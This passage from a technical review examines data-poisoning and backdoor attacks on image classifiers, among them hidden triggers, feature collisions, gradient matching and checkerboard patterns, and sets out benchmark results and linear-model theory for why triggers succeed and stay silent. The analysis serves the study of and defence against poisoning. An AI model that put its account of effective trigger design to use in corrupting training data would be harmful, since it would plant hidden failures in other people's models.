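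Saha and colleagues had the harder task of making their attack work on unseen photographs. Their main experiments used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with every layer frozen except the last. They picked ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a two-class classifier for each pair. In one pair, the source class was coffee pots and the target class was Scottish deerhounds.

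For each class, the experiment used separate sets of 200 images for making poisoned examples, 800 for training and 100 for testing, so the attacker never used the victim's own images. The attacker added 100 poisoned examples to the 800 clean target images. The trigger was a 30-by-30-pixel patch covering 1.8% of the image, and it was tested at ten random positions on each of the 100 source-class test images.

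| | Clean classifier | Poisoned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Accuracy on triggered source images | 98.7% | 43.7% |

The patch had almost no effect on the clean classifier. After training on poisoned images that did not contain the patch, the same kind of classifier got only 43.7% of patched images right, though this result varied a good deal, with a reported spread of 15 percentage points. The drop is strong evidence that the poisoned examples taught the final layer to respond to the trigger.

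The attack did not depend on the two classes being very different. Accuracy on triggered source images fell from 94.7% to 41.9% with ten pairs of dog breeds, and from 99.7% to 42.8% with ten hand-picked pairs. It fell furthest, from 99.3% to 18.2%, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. That test used 800 poisoned examples and a patch that covered 6% of the image and always appeared in the same corner. Any of these differences could have made the attack stronger.

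Saha and colleagues separately varied the patch size on the ImageNet pairs. Attack success rose from 37% with a patch 15 pixels wide to 56% at 30 pixels and 88% at 60 pixels. This fits the prediction that a stronger trigger moves more images across the boundary. But the 60-pixel patch covers 7% of the image, and they note that a larger patch may also hide the object, which would cause errors without any backdoor.

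They also varied the number of poisoned examples and compared their attack with BadNets, which uses visible triggers and wrong labels:

| Poisoned examples | Clean accuracy | Success of hidden-trigger attack | Success of BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.8% | 39.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 98.2% | 56.3% | 57.6% |
| 200 | 97.6% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| 400 | 96.1% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

This comparison is probably the best evidence for the whole argument. If a final layer responds only to features, a feature vector from a patched coffee pot with a false label should have much the same effect as one from a slightly altered deerhound with a true label. The two attacks differed by at most 5 percentage points, far less than the variation between class pairs.

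With 100 poisoned examples, almost 44% of the triggered source images did not cross the decision boundary. Imperfect collisions are probably not the main reason, because BadNets needs no collisions and still failed on 42%. When Gu and colleagues trained a whole network on digits with a visible trigger, the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time. So the main limit in the frozen-feature experiment seems to be how well a final layer can use a small patch at varying positions when the features it relies on were not trained to detect that patch.

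The model of Seddik and Seddik supports the same conclusion. In it, some triggered images stay on the source side however strong the trigger is, because the evidence for their class is too strong. But their formula puts this share at 2.3% or less when poisoned examples are rare. The other failures would have to come from a trigger that is too weak or from too few poisoned examples.

But the formula does not fit the experiment closely. If a clean classifier separates two classes with 97.7% accuracy, and α is measured relative to the scatter of the data, the formula predicts a success rate of 31% when πα² is 1. The predicted rate rises to 60%, 84% and 95% when πα² is 2, 4 and 8. The success rates Saha and colleagues measured rose more slowly as they doubled the number of poisoned examples. That could be because they averaged over easy and difficult class pairs, or because 100 poisoned examples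 alongside 800 clean ones are too many to count as rare.

#### What the published plot can show

Saha and colleagues illustrate the moving boundary by plotting the feature vectors for one pair of classes before and after the attack. Before the attack, most of the triggered source images are on the source side of the boundary. Afterwards, some have moved to the target side, but many have not.

The plot reduces 4,096 dimensions to two, and the researchers chose the horizontal axis to run along the classifier's weight vector w. A point's horizontal position is therefore its score, up to a constant and a change of scale, so the plot correctly shows which side of the boundary each image is on. But two images at the same spot in the plot can be far apart in the other 4,094 dimensions, so the plot can't be used to confirm that the poisoned examples collide with triggered source images.

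The points move in the plot because training changes w, which determines the direction from which the plot shows them. Their feature vectors don't change, because the extractor is frozen.

#### More than two classes

Any misclassified source image counts as a success for the attacker when there are only two classes, but with more classes the target class must score higher than all the others as well. In Saha and colleagues' 20-class test, 400 poisoned examples gave a 69% success rate, compared with 79% for the same number in the two-class test. Clean accuracy on the source class was 84%, so the 20-class classifiers were less reliable even without the trigger.

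With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the success rate was 36% for 400 poisoned examples, 49% for 600, 59% for 800 and 63% for 1,000. The mechanism still worked at this scale, but it needed about eight times as many poisoned examples to roughly match the result from 100 examples with two classes.

### Independent tests

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, repeated several poisoning attacks under common conditions, with 100 trials for most tests. They first rebuilt the CIFAR-10 version of the hidden-trigger attack, but with all ten classes, and it succeeded in 69% of trials. Then they changed one part of the set-up at a time:

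| Set-up | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt version (adapted AlexNet, patch of 8 by 8 pixels) | 69% |
| Patch of 5 by 5 pixels | 33% |
| Patch of 3 by 3 pixels | 20% |
| ResNet-18, a more modern network, in place of AlexNet | 18% |
| ResNet-18 with an extractor pretrained on separate data | 25% |
| Pretraining on randomly cropped and flipped images | 11% |

The strong effect of patch size agrees with the earlier experiments. The other results are more damaging, because random cropping and flipping are standard practice and a victim was far more likely to use ResNet-18 than AlexNet.

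Schwarzschild and colleagues also designed two benchmarks for frozen-feature training. In the first, the victim trained the final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker could use a 5-by-5-pixel patch and change pixel values by up to 8 out of 255. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded in 10% of trials on this benchmark and 3% on the second, which used a dataset of somewhat larger images. The attacker had the victim's exact extractor in both, so a mismatch between extractors cannot explain the low success rates.

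The geometric argument does not rule out such results, because its conclusion depends on three conditions: the poisoned examples must match the triggered images closely, training must fit them, and the resulting push must be large enough for new images. In the same benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the *Poison Frogs* attack, which aims at one known image, with the same extractor and the same limit on pixel changes. With 100 poisoned examples it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 2% for the hidden-trigger attack. Collisions that could move a known image were evidently possible in this network, so the hidden-trigger attack's weak point was probably generalizing from the images the attacker had used to new photographs with the trigger.

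## What happens when the whole network is retrained?

The argument for frozen features assumes that the extractor h is the same before and after training, so that h(p) and h(T(s)) stay as close as the attacker made them. End-to-end training leaves the victim with a different extractor, h′, and the bound on the gap between the scores becomes

|g(p) − g(T(s))| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h′(p) − h′(T(s))‖

The attacker made the distance small only under h, and retraining can increase it again. The poisoned example p has the target class's label, but in feature space it is far from the other images with that label, so one way to fit the label is to move p back among them.

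### How training can undo a collision

The two-feature example can be extended to show this. Suppose the extractor computes its features from three properties of an image: u, what the image visibly shows (1 for the target class, −1 for the source class), q, the strength of the trigger patch, and n, the strength of the attacker's faint noise. The features are

a = u − kn

b = q + kn

where k is the extractor's sensitivity to the noise.

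| Image | u | q | n | (a, b) if k = 2 | (a, b) if k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source image | −1 | 0 | 0 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Clean target image | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Poisoned example | 1 | 0 | 1 | (−1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Triggered source image | −1 | 2 | 0 | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |

With k = 2, the feature vectors are the same as in the earlier example, so with a frozen extractor the boundary turns and the triggered image changes sides. If training can also change k, it can instead lower k below 1. The poisoned example's first feature, 1 − k, is then positive, and the old boundary a = 0 classifies every training image correctly. The triggered source image stays at (−1, 2), on the source side, so the attack fails.

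Both solutions fit the training data perfectly. They differ only in how they classify the triggered source image, which is not in that data. Gradient descent could reach either solution or a mixture of the two, so only an experiment can show what a real network learns.

### One poisoned frog, then fifty

Shafahi and colleagues took a small version of AlexNet that they had already trained on CIFAR-10, added poisoned images to the training data, and trained all the layers for ten more passes. As in their frozen-feature experiments, the attack used no trigger and targeted a single image.

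In the first test, that image was an airplane, and the only poisoned example was a frog whose features matched the airplane's. Before retraining, the two overlapped in a plot of the feature space. After retraining, the poisoned frog was back among the other frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the attack had failed. The final layer's boundary had barely moved, whereas with frozen features it had rotated by 23 degrees on average.

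Shafahi and colleagues' explanation is similar to the example with k. They say the collision exploited flaws in the network's early layers, and that training on the poisoned frog with the label "frog" corrected those flaws. If they are right, an attacker who relies only on faint noise trains the network to ignore that noise.

The researchers then made the poisoned images harder to separate from the attacked image. They started with 50 different images and blended a copy of the attacked image into each one at 30% opacity before matching the features. With birds as the attacked images and dogs as the poisoned ones, the attack now succeeded about 60% of the time. Each setting had only 30 trials, so the standard error is about 9 percentage points. With airplanes and frogs, it succeeded against 53% of randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the 50 correctly classified airplanes with the lowest confidence.

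Even when the attack succeeded, the final layer's boundary moved by only fractions of a degree. Retraining instead moved the poisoned images' feature vectors towards the class on their labels, and the attacked image's feature vector moved with them, across the nearly stationary boundary. An attack on a trainable extractor can therefore succeed by moving the image's features, whereas with a frozen extractor those features are fixed and the boundary has to move to produce the same wrong answer.

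The overlay and the variety of images both make it harder for the network to undo the collision. Lowering k removes the effect of the noise, but not the faint airplane that all 50 poisoned frogs share. The network can fit their labels by treating some of the airplane's content as evidence for "frog", and the real airplane has that content too. When Shafahi and colleagues made all the poisoned examples from a single frog, the attack failed, which they attributed to the network learning to resist alterations of that one picture. It also failed when they left out the overlay or the feature matching. They illustrated these comparisons with a single airplane, so the evidence that the attack needs the overlay, the feature matching and a variety of frogs is weaker than the evidence that the combination works.

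The overlay also makes this a weaker precedent for a hidden trigger, because the training images now contain a faint copy of the picture the attacker will use later. At 30% opacity a person will often miss the copy, and at 50% it is noticeable. The experiment therefore shows that end-to-end training can make a network misclassify an unlabelled image, but this network was trained on images that contained a faint copy of it.

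Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the result also depended on details of the set-up. Their rebuilt version, which used 50 poisoned examples and an already trained network that the victim trained further, succeeded in 92% of trials. It succeeded in 51% with standard data augmentation, and in only 7% when they mirrored the attacked image before giving it to the network. The method is a long way from being a backdoor, because it usually fails even on a mirror image of the known photograph. Some of the poisoned images were also visibly distorted, and one cat was no longer recognisable.

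### Retraining the upper layers only

Saha and colleagues tested their hidden-trigger attack under a milder form of retraining. They computed the collisions in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and froze all the convolutional layers. The victim then trained either the final layer alone or all three fully connected layers above the convolutional ones, starting those layers from random weights.

| | Final layer trained | Three layers trained |
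|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy on triggered source images | 50.4% | 64.6% |

Training three layers instead of one reduced the average attack success rate from 49.6% to 35.4%. The researchers expected a reduction, but its size is uncertain because there were only ten class pairs and their results varied by 16 to 18 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the two averages.

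If the two images had exactly the same features, retraining the layers above could not separate them. So the drop occurred either because the matches were imperfect and the new layers magnified the remaining differences, or because the three layers learned a rule that fit the poisoned examples but not new photographs. A single linear layer has less capacity to do either. The attack still had a substantial effect, but the test did not cover the harder case, in which the victim also retrains the convolutional layers that produced the collision.

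### Training from scratch

A victim who trains from scratch starts with random weights and with the poisoned images already in the data. The attacker can compute collisions in another trained network, but the victim's feature space does not exist yet.

Schwarzschild and colleagues included retraining the whole network in their benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could alter 500 of the 50,000 training images, with the same limits on pixel changes and patch size as in the frozen-feature version. They trained three architectures, one of which the attacker knew, and averaged the results. On TinyImageNet, the attacker could alter 250 images and knew the victim's architecture.

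| Attack | Type | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | One known image | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | One known image | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | One known image | 2.3% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | One known image | 26% | 32% |
| Label-consistent | Backdoor | 1.0% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger | Backdoor | 2.7% | 0% |

The first three attacks place the poisoned examples near or around the attacked image in feature space. On CIFAR-10 they did hardly better than no attack. Without an attack, a classifier that is 92% accurate and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes will give an image any particular wrong label about 1% of the time. The unfamiliar architectures can't explain the failure, because even if all the hidden-trigger attack's successes had come from the one architecture the attacker knew, its success rate there would have been only 8%.

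The label-consistent attack also failed, even though its poisoned images contain the trigger. The benchmark's limit on pixel changes also applied to the trigger, so the patch in those images was very faint. The benchmark's strict conditions therefore explain some of the low scores, and the hidden-trigger attack's 2.7% reflects more than how well collisions survive retraining.

Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials on TinyImageNet, which shows that an attack designed in one network's feature space can sometimes survive training from scratch. It places the attacked image near the centre of the region enclosed by the poisoned examples, so the attack can tolerate some change in the features. However, there were only 25 trials, and the same method almost never worked on CIFAR-10. Witches' Brew, which does not try to match features, was the only attack that did reasonably well on both datasets.

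### Imitating the weight update

*Witches' Brew* uses gradient matching. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea to create a backdoor whose trigger appears in no training image.

A network learns in many small steps, each of which changes its weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error on some training images. That direction is the negative of the gradient, a list with one number for each weight. An attacker with no need for secrecy could add source images with the trigger, labelled as the target class, as BadNets does, and their gradient, G_trigger, would steer the weights towards a backdoor. Souri and colleagues consider an attacker who can't add those images and instead looks for small changes to correctly labelled images that produce a similar gradient, G_poison.

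If the network takes a small step of size η along the poisoned images' gradient, its loss on the mislabelled triggered images changes by approximately

−η × (G_trigger · G_poison)

This is negative whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The network then moves closer to giving triggered source images the target label, even though it has not seen any. The attacker therefore minimises

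1 − (G_trigger · G_poison) / (‖G_trigger‖ × ‖G_poison‖)

which is 0 if the gradients point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular.

This also clarifies why feature collisions work with a frozen extractor. With the usual loss function, an image's contribution to the gradient for wₖ, the final layer's weights for class k, is

(pₖ − yₖ) × h(x)

where pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 if the image has that label and 0 otherwise. Two images with the same feature vector and the same label make identical contributions. When only the final layer is in training, a perfect collision is therefore also a perfect gradient match. The gradients for earlier layers depend on the activations in those layers too, where a slightly altered deerhound still differs from a coffee pot with a patch. So a collision just before the final layer does not reproduce the updates that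 a mislabelled coffee pot would cause lower down.

Gradient matching does not require collisions either. G_poison is averaged over hundreds of poisoned images, so it can point in the right direction even if no single image has the features of a triggered source image.

The formula for the change in loss holds only for a small step from the current weights, but a full training run takes thousands of steps. Souri and colleagues therefore retrained their own stand-in network on the poisoned images from time to time and adjusted the images to the new weights. This raised the success rate from 63% to 85%, which suggests that updating the images as the network changes matters a good deal. They also found that, during the victim's training, the two gradients lined up best for the poisoned images that worked best, as expected from the theory.

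### What gradient matching achieved

In the main experiment, Souri and colleagues altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changing pixel values by at most 16 out of 255, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The trigger was an 8-by-8-pixel patch. The attacker knew the architecture of the victim's network but not its starting weights.

| | Clean network | Poisoned network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all ordinary images | 92.3% | 92.2% |
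| Accuracy on ordinary source images | 92.4% | 91.5% |

The poisoned network classified 85.3% of the triggered source images as the target class and only 13% correctly. With two other architectures, the attack success rates were 73% and 75%. These figures are averages, and success differed greatly between class pairs. Souri and colleagues report that individual runs ranged from low to nearly complete success.

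They also compared three attacks using the same pairs of classes, number of poisoned images and limit on pixel changes. Averaged over three architectures, the older hidden-trigger attack and the label-consistent attack each succeeded 4% of the time, while gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time. The pixel limit was twice the one in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark and the patch was larger, so tight limits alone don't explain why the hidden-trigger attack failed in that benchmark.

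The clearest evidence that collisions are unnecessary comes from a variant in which the poisoned images could belong to any class. It succeeded 42% of the time with 1% of the training images poisoned and 67% with 3%. Suppose a poisoned image shows a truck, and "truck" is neither the source nor the target class. If its features matched those of a triggered source image, training on its correct label would teach the network to classify triggered images as trucks, which wouldn't help the attacker. But its gradient can still contribute to an average that points towards the target class. Some of the poisoned images presumably did belong to the target class, and the attack worked better when all of them did, so class membership still helps.

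Closeness in feature space before training can therefore produce a hidden trigger, but it is not required. Abbasi and colleagues likewise treat gradient matching as distinct from explicit feature collision. The usual geometric account correctly describes how a final layer can learn an unseen trigger from a frozen extractor, but it may not explain a backdoor in a network trained from scratch, which could form without an initial collision.

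The success rate of gradient matching fell to 37% when pixel changes were limited to 8 out of 255. It was about 30% when the attacker prepared the images with a single ResNet-18 and the victim used a different architecture, though preparing them with several other architectures together raised it to 54%. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, the attack worked 41% to 44% of the time, and the poisoned networks were 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than clean networks.

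Adversarial training, which makes small-change collisions much harder to find, reduced the attack's success rate from 85% to 53%. One might expect a larger drop if the attack depended on collisions. But the victim trained only against pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255, while the attacker could make changes of up to 16, so the comparison does not establish whether the attack depends on collisions.

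### Where the features end up

However the network is trained, a successful backdoor puts triggered source images on the target side of the final decision boundary. When the feature extractor is trainable, the images can move to that side in feature space. (This freedom can help the attacker as well as the victim. In Seddik and Seddik's theory, a network that learns its features can pick up a weaker trigger.) Two recent studies plotted how the images moved in networks trained on images that contained the trigger.

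In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) trained a 110-layer network from scratch on CIFAR-10 after adding a small L-shaped trigger to 1% of the images and giving them the wrong label. In a two-dimensional plot of the pixel values, triggered images were indistinguishable from ordinary images of their own class. In a plot of the features just before the final layer, triggered images from all nine other classes had moved towards the average of the target class and were grouped in a compact region near it.

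Granziol attributes the movement to neural collapse, the tendency of each class's training images to bunch around a common point in feature space once a network fits them almost perfectly. Each image moves towards the point for its labelled class. A stop sign with a sticker, mislabelled as a speed-limit sign, therefore moves towards the speed-limit signs, and other stop signs with the same sticker move with it because they share that feature. The same tendency would explain why the single poisoned frog of Shafahi and colleagues, which was labelled as a frog, went back to the frogs. The airplane did not move with it because the two images had only fragile noise in common.

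The bunching may be incomplete, however. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plotted the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 at several stages of training on CIFAR-10. Poisoned images from BadNets quickly formed a cluster and never merged with the clean images of the target class. The cluster later split into smaller groups, which the researchers interpret as traces of what the images originally showed. Poisoned images from the label-consistent attack instead began scattered among the clusters of several classes and gradually merged into the target class.

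That difference makes sense if training has to reconcile an image's label with its content. A label-consistent image shows the target class, so once the network can recognise that class despite the attacker's alterations, it groups the image with the rest of the class. A BadNets image shows something else, and only the trigger connects it to its label. But the plots used t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together and can distort the distances between clusters. Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the network's activations during training to estimate how much information each layer carried, and a network trained without that noise might organise its features somewhat differently.

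For visible triggers with wrong labels, Granziol's plots showed triggered images close to the target class, while those of Liu and colleagues showed them in a separate cluster. Both can be right, because a trigger can move an image most of the way from its own class to the target class but still leave it short of the clean images there. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) supports this reading. It found at least as much neural collapse in clean networks as in backdoored ones across all its measures, as one would expect if the target class contained a second group of images that never fully blended in.

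## Why does the backdoor stay silent on ordinary inputs?

A backdoored network applies the same weights to every image, whether or not it contains the trigger, so the weights that respond to the trigger are always in use. They hardly affect ordinary images because those images have almost no component along the trigger direction.

With a linear final layer, the argument takes two lines. Suppose poisoning adds ku to the layer's weights, where u is a vector of length 1 pointing along the trigger direction and k is a positive number. Apart from a change in the constant, the score of an image x then rises by

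k × (u · h(x))

The product u · h(x) is the image's component along the trigger direction. If this component is about the same for all ordinary images, the constant can cancel its effect, and their scores hardly change. The trigger increases the component by ‖δ‖ on average, where δ is the trigger direction, so it raises the score by k‖δ‖. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a comparison of backdoor attacks, similarly describes the attack as shifting an input in feature space, after which the simple layers that follow pass the shift on almost linearly.

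The explanation has three premises:

- Ordinary images vary little along the trigger direction.
- The trigger shifts an image's features a long way along it.
- The model has enough freedom to fit the ordinary images and the poisoned ones at the same time.

### The two-feature example with noise

In the two-feature example, every clean source image was at exactly (−1, 0) and every clean target image at (1, 0). Poisoning turned the boundary from a = 0 to a + b = 0, and no clean image changed sides. Real images scatter around such points. Let the class evidence a vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 and the trigger evidence b with a standard deviation of σ, independently and following normal distributions. If the boundary stays at a + b = 0, then

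clean accuracy = Φ(1 / √(0.4² + σ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Boundary | Standard deviation of trigger evidence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 (before poisoning) | any | 99.4% |
| a + b = 0 (after poisoning) | 0.1 | 99.2% |
| a + b = 0 (after poisoning) | 0.4 | 96.1% |

With σ = 0.1, the backdoor causes about one extra mistake in 700 images, which a user would not notice. With σ = 0.4, it causes about one in 30. In both poisoned cases, the attack success rate equals the clean accuracy because triggered source images have the same average score as clean target images, +1.

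The size of the trigger's shift matters as much as σ. A trigger that shifts b by 0.5 instead of 2 needs the steeper boundary a + 4b = 0, which multiplies the noise in b by four. Clean accuracy is then 96.1% even with σ = 0.1. So the first two premises amount to the single condition that ordinary variation along the trigger direction is small compared with the trigger's shift.

### How much do ordinary images vary along the trigger direction?

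Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this condition in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. In their setting, the poisoned examples carry the trigger and the attacker's label. Two terms limit the poisoned model's error on clean data. The first is the ordinary error of learning from a finite sample. The second grows with the share of clean images that lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from their class average, measured along the trigger direction.

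The trigger in the two-feature example has length 2, so a quarter of it is 0.5. Fewer than one clean image in a million lies that far out when σ = 0.1, but 21% do when σ = 0.4. The bound is loose, since accuracy actually fell by only about 3 percentage points at σ = 0.4, but it depends on the right quantity. Wang and colleagues proved a similar bound for errors on triggered images. They also proved lower bounds, so some errors are unavoidable when clean images fall in the region into which the trigger moves others.

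An attack counts as successful here if, as the training data grow, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered data shrink as fast as an unpoisoned model's errors on clean data. For normally distributed data, the best trigger points in the direction of smallest variance, and its length must grow in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million therefore requires a trigger only 41% longer. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, as in the always-dark corner of the digit images in *BadNets*, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds.

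Wang and colleagues argue that photographs come close to this extreme because they occupy only a thin part of pixel space, and that this explains why invisible triggers can work. But the theorem assumes a learner that can eventually learn any pattern, however faint, and a network trained with limited time and data may never do so.

Their own tests leave the importance of direction uncertain. In a simulation with two-dimensional data, errors on triggered inputs were lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variance. That direction was also perpendicular to the line between the class averages, so either property could have been responsible. They also measured how far four attacks on CIFAR-10 shifted each dimension relative to its usual spread. The three newer attacks shifted the low-variance dimensions more than BadNets did. But BadNets can succeed more than 99% of the time,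 so the measurement doesn't show that low variance made the other attacks work better.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes and varied the direction of the trigger while keeping its strength fixed. The attack worked best along the directions in which the images varied least. They proved the same result for linear classifiers trained with squared loss. Their intuitive explanation is that the clean data give the classifier hardly any signal along these directions to counteract the poisoned data.

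#### What the checkerboard pattern adds

*Checkerboard* uses the same principle to design a trigger for correctly labelled images. On this account, a pattern stands out if it shifts images by a large amount relative to how much they naturally vary in that direction. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so photographs vary little along a pattern that makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker. Whether a network learns the pattern also depends on the number of poisoned images and on how training goes, so the researchers tested that by experiment.

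The results on CIFAR-10 fit the dormancy argument. The researchers added the pattern to 20 of the 50,000 training images and changed no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255. The poisoned networks classified 95.7% of the triggered test images as the target class. Networks trained on clean data did so for only 5.2%, so the pattern did not already resemble the target class. On clean images, the poisoned networks were 94.6% accurate, compared with 94.1% for the networks trained on clean data.

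A comparison of other patterns of the same maximum strength is harder to reconcile with the argument:

| Pattern | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6% |
| Computed from the measured variation of the images, any colours allowed | 10.2% |
| Computed from the measured variation of the images, lightness changes only | 93.5% |
| Checkerboard with squares of 2 by 2 pixels | 33.9% |
| Checkerboard with squares of one pixel | 95.7% |

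Using a direction in which ordinary images hardly vary helps keep a backdoor silent, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the backdoor. When the researchers searched for a low-variation pattern without restricting colour, the result did far worse than the pattern they found by allowing only changes in lightness, which reached 93.5%, even though the unrestricted search included lightness-only patterns. Their estimate of the images' variation may have been inaccurate, but both searches used the same estimate. They suggest that colour patterns can be statistically distinctive without giving networks a stable cue. Variation in pixel space is also a poor guide to variation in feature space, where the final layer operates.

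### How far does the trigger have to shift the features?

A stronger trigger can make a backdoor more reliable while reducing its effect on ordinary inputs. When Wang and colleagues raised the pixel value of a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 from 15 to 30, attack success rose from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%. This agrees with the two-feature example, in which a stronger trigger requires a smaller turn of the boundary.

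But the trigger can differ in strength between training and use. The size of a sticker on a real stop sign is limited, for example. Flynn and colleagues therefore kept the test trigger fixed and varied only the trigger's strength in the poisoned training images. As that strength increased, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose, while attack success peaked at a moderate strength and then declined.

The decline has a simple cause. If the trigger shifts the poisoned training examples by t units, the widest-margin boundary gives the trigger evidence b a weight of 2/t. A test trigger with a fixed shift of 1 then adds 2/t to the score:

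| Shift in training | Weight on b | Score of a source image with a test trigger of shift 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

When the trigger used in training is very strong, poisoned images are so easy to separate from clean source images that the classifier needs little weight on b. A weaker trigger applied later then has little effect. The example does not reproduce the low success of weak training triggers, because it assumes that training always fits the poisoned example. In the linear model of Flynn and colleagues, the weight along the trigger direction is proportional to α / (B + Cα²), where α is the trigger's strength in training and B and C do not depend on α. The weight rises with α until α = √(B/C), then falls.

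#### Fewer poisoned examples need a stronger trigger

In Seddik and Seddik's model, a linear classifier separates two normally distributed classes. The model also predicts that if the attacker poisons a small fraction π of the source class, any loss of clean accuracy is of order π², so halving the fraction cuts the loss to about a quarter.

To first order, the poison moves the boundary slightly closer to the source class and farther from the target class, so the source class loses a little accuracy and the target class gains nearly the same amount. Overall accuracy therefore barely changes, though checking each class separately might reveal the shift. In the gradient-matching experiment of Souri and colleagues, accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points across all classes but by 0.9 points on the source class. Exact cancellation depends on the two classes being equally common and having the same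 spread, which is rarely true of real data sets.

Seddik and Seddik then let the model learn a feature of its own. They added one unit that squares its input:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

Here u is the direction the unit responds to, and β is the strength of its response. Training sets β to zero unless the data is poisoned, in which case β becomes non-zero and the unit detects the trigger.

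Squaring helps a backdoor stay silent. Suppose ordinary images typically have a component of size 1 along u, while the trigger adds 4. A linear unit responds about 4 times as strongly to the trigger as to ordinary variation, and the squared unit about 16 times as strongly. The squared unit can therefore move triggered images across the boundary while disturbing ordinary images less than a linear unit would.

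The required trigger strength grows as π^(−1/2) with fixed features, but only as π^(−1/4) with the learned one. The limiting formulas, which apply to small fractions and strong triggers, are

fixed features: α = (1/T) × √(2κ / ((1 − κ)π))

learned feature: α = (1/T) × (4κ / ((1 − κ)π))^(1/4)

S measures how well separated the classes are, and T measures how much the trigger stands out from ordinary variation. For an attack success rate of 50%, κ = S² / (1 + 2S²).

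Take S = 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of 93.3%, and T = 1. Then κ = 2.25/5.5 ≈ 0.41, and the formulas give these strengths:

| Poisoned share of the source class | Strength with fixed features | Strength with a learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 37.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.01% | 117.7 | 12.9 |

Putting the values for 1% into the exact formulas gives a clean accuracy of about 93.2% in both cases. The backdoor succeeds half the time and causes roughly one extra mistake in 700 ordinary images.

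The paper describes T as large, and the trigger as easier for the attacker, when the trigger points in a direction in which the data already vary, but its own formula implies the opposite. The formula is T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where v is the trigger's direction and Σ is the covariance matrix of the data within each class. If the data have standard deviation s along v, and v is one of the main axes of variation, then T = 1/s, so T is largest where clean data vary least. With s = 0.1, T is 10 and the two strengths for 1% poison drop to 1.2 and 0.4. The formula is therefore consistent with the findings of Wang and colleagues and of Flynn and colleagues. In the image experiments of Seddik and Seddik, the trigger pointed in the direction of greatest variation, which by the formula is the direction that needs the strongest trigger.

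In those experiments, the fitted slopes were close to −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the model with the squared unit. The researchers also trained neural networks with either nearly fixed or freely changing features, and those with freely changing features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction. Both results concern poisoned examples that are mislabelled and carry the trigger. We can therefore infer little from the π^(−1/4) rule about hidden-trigger attacks on networks trained end to end, where training can undo a feature collision.

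### Does the model have room for both tasks?

A backdoored classifier has to label ordinary images correctly while giving different labels to the same images with a trigger. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out when this is possible. They define a model class's memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of inputs it can label arbitrarily while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly. The inputs in these sets occur with probability zero in the clean data.

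They proved that a backdoor can succeed only if this capacity is at least 1 for the sets that a trigger can produce from source-class inputs. If it is, an attacker can always create a backdoor with enough poisoned examples. As in the other theories, these examples are mislabelled and carry the trigger. They assumed that some classifier in the hypothesis class labels all clean data correctly and that training finds a classifier with no errors on the training set.

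Linear classifiers illustrate the idea most clearly. Suppose all ordinary inputs lie in a subspace with s dimensions, but the classifier works in d dimensions. Let w* be weights in that subspace that label ordinary inputs correctly, and let η be a trigger at right angles to the subspace. Adding kη to the weights gives

score of an ordinary input = w* · x + k(η · x) = w* · x

score of the same input with the trigger = w* · x + k‖η‖²

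Scores on ordinary inputs do not change, because η · x is zero for every ordinary input x. A large enough k moves every triggered input to the target side. Ordinary data leave d − s independent directions unused, and the memorization capacity is at least d − s, so the classifier has room for at least that many different triggers.

If d is much larger than s, the attacker does not need to know which directions are unused. In a space of 4,096 dimensions where the data occupy only 40, on average only about 1% of a random vector's squared length lies within the data's subspace. Manoj and Blum proved that a random trigger then works with high probability. Random noise failed in the checkerboard comparison, but this doesn't refute the proof, because those 20 poisoned images were correctly labelled and the network could learn them from their normal content.

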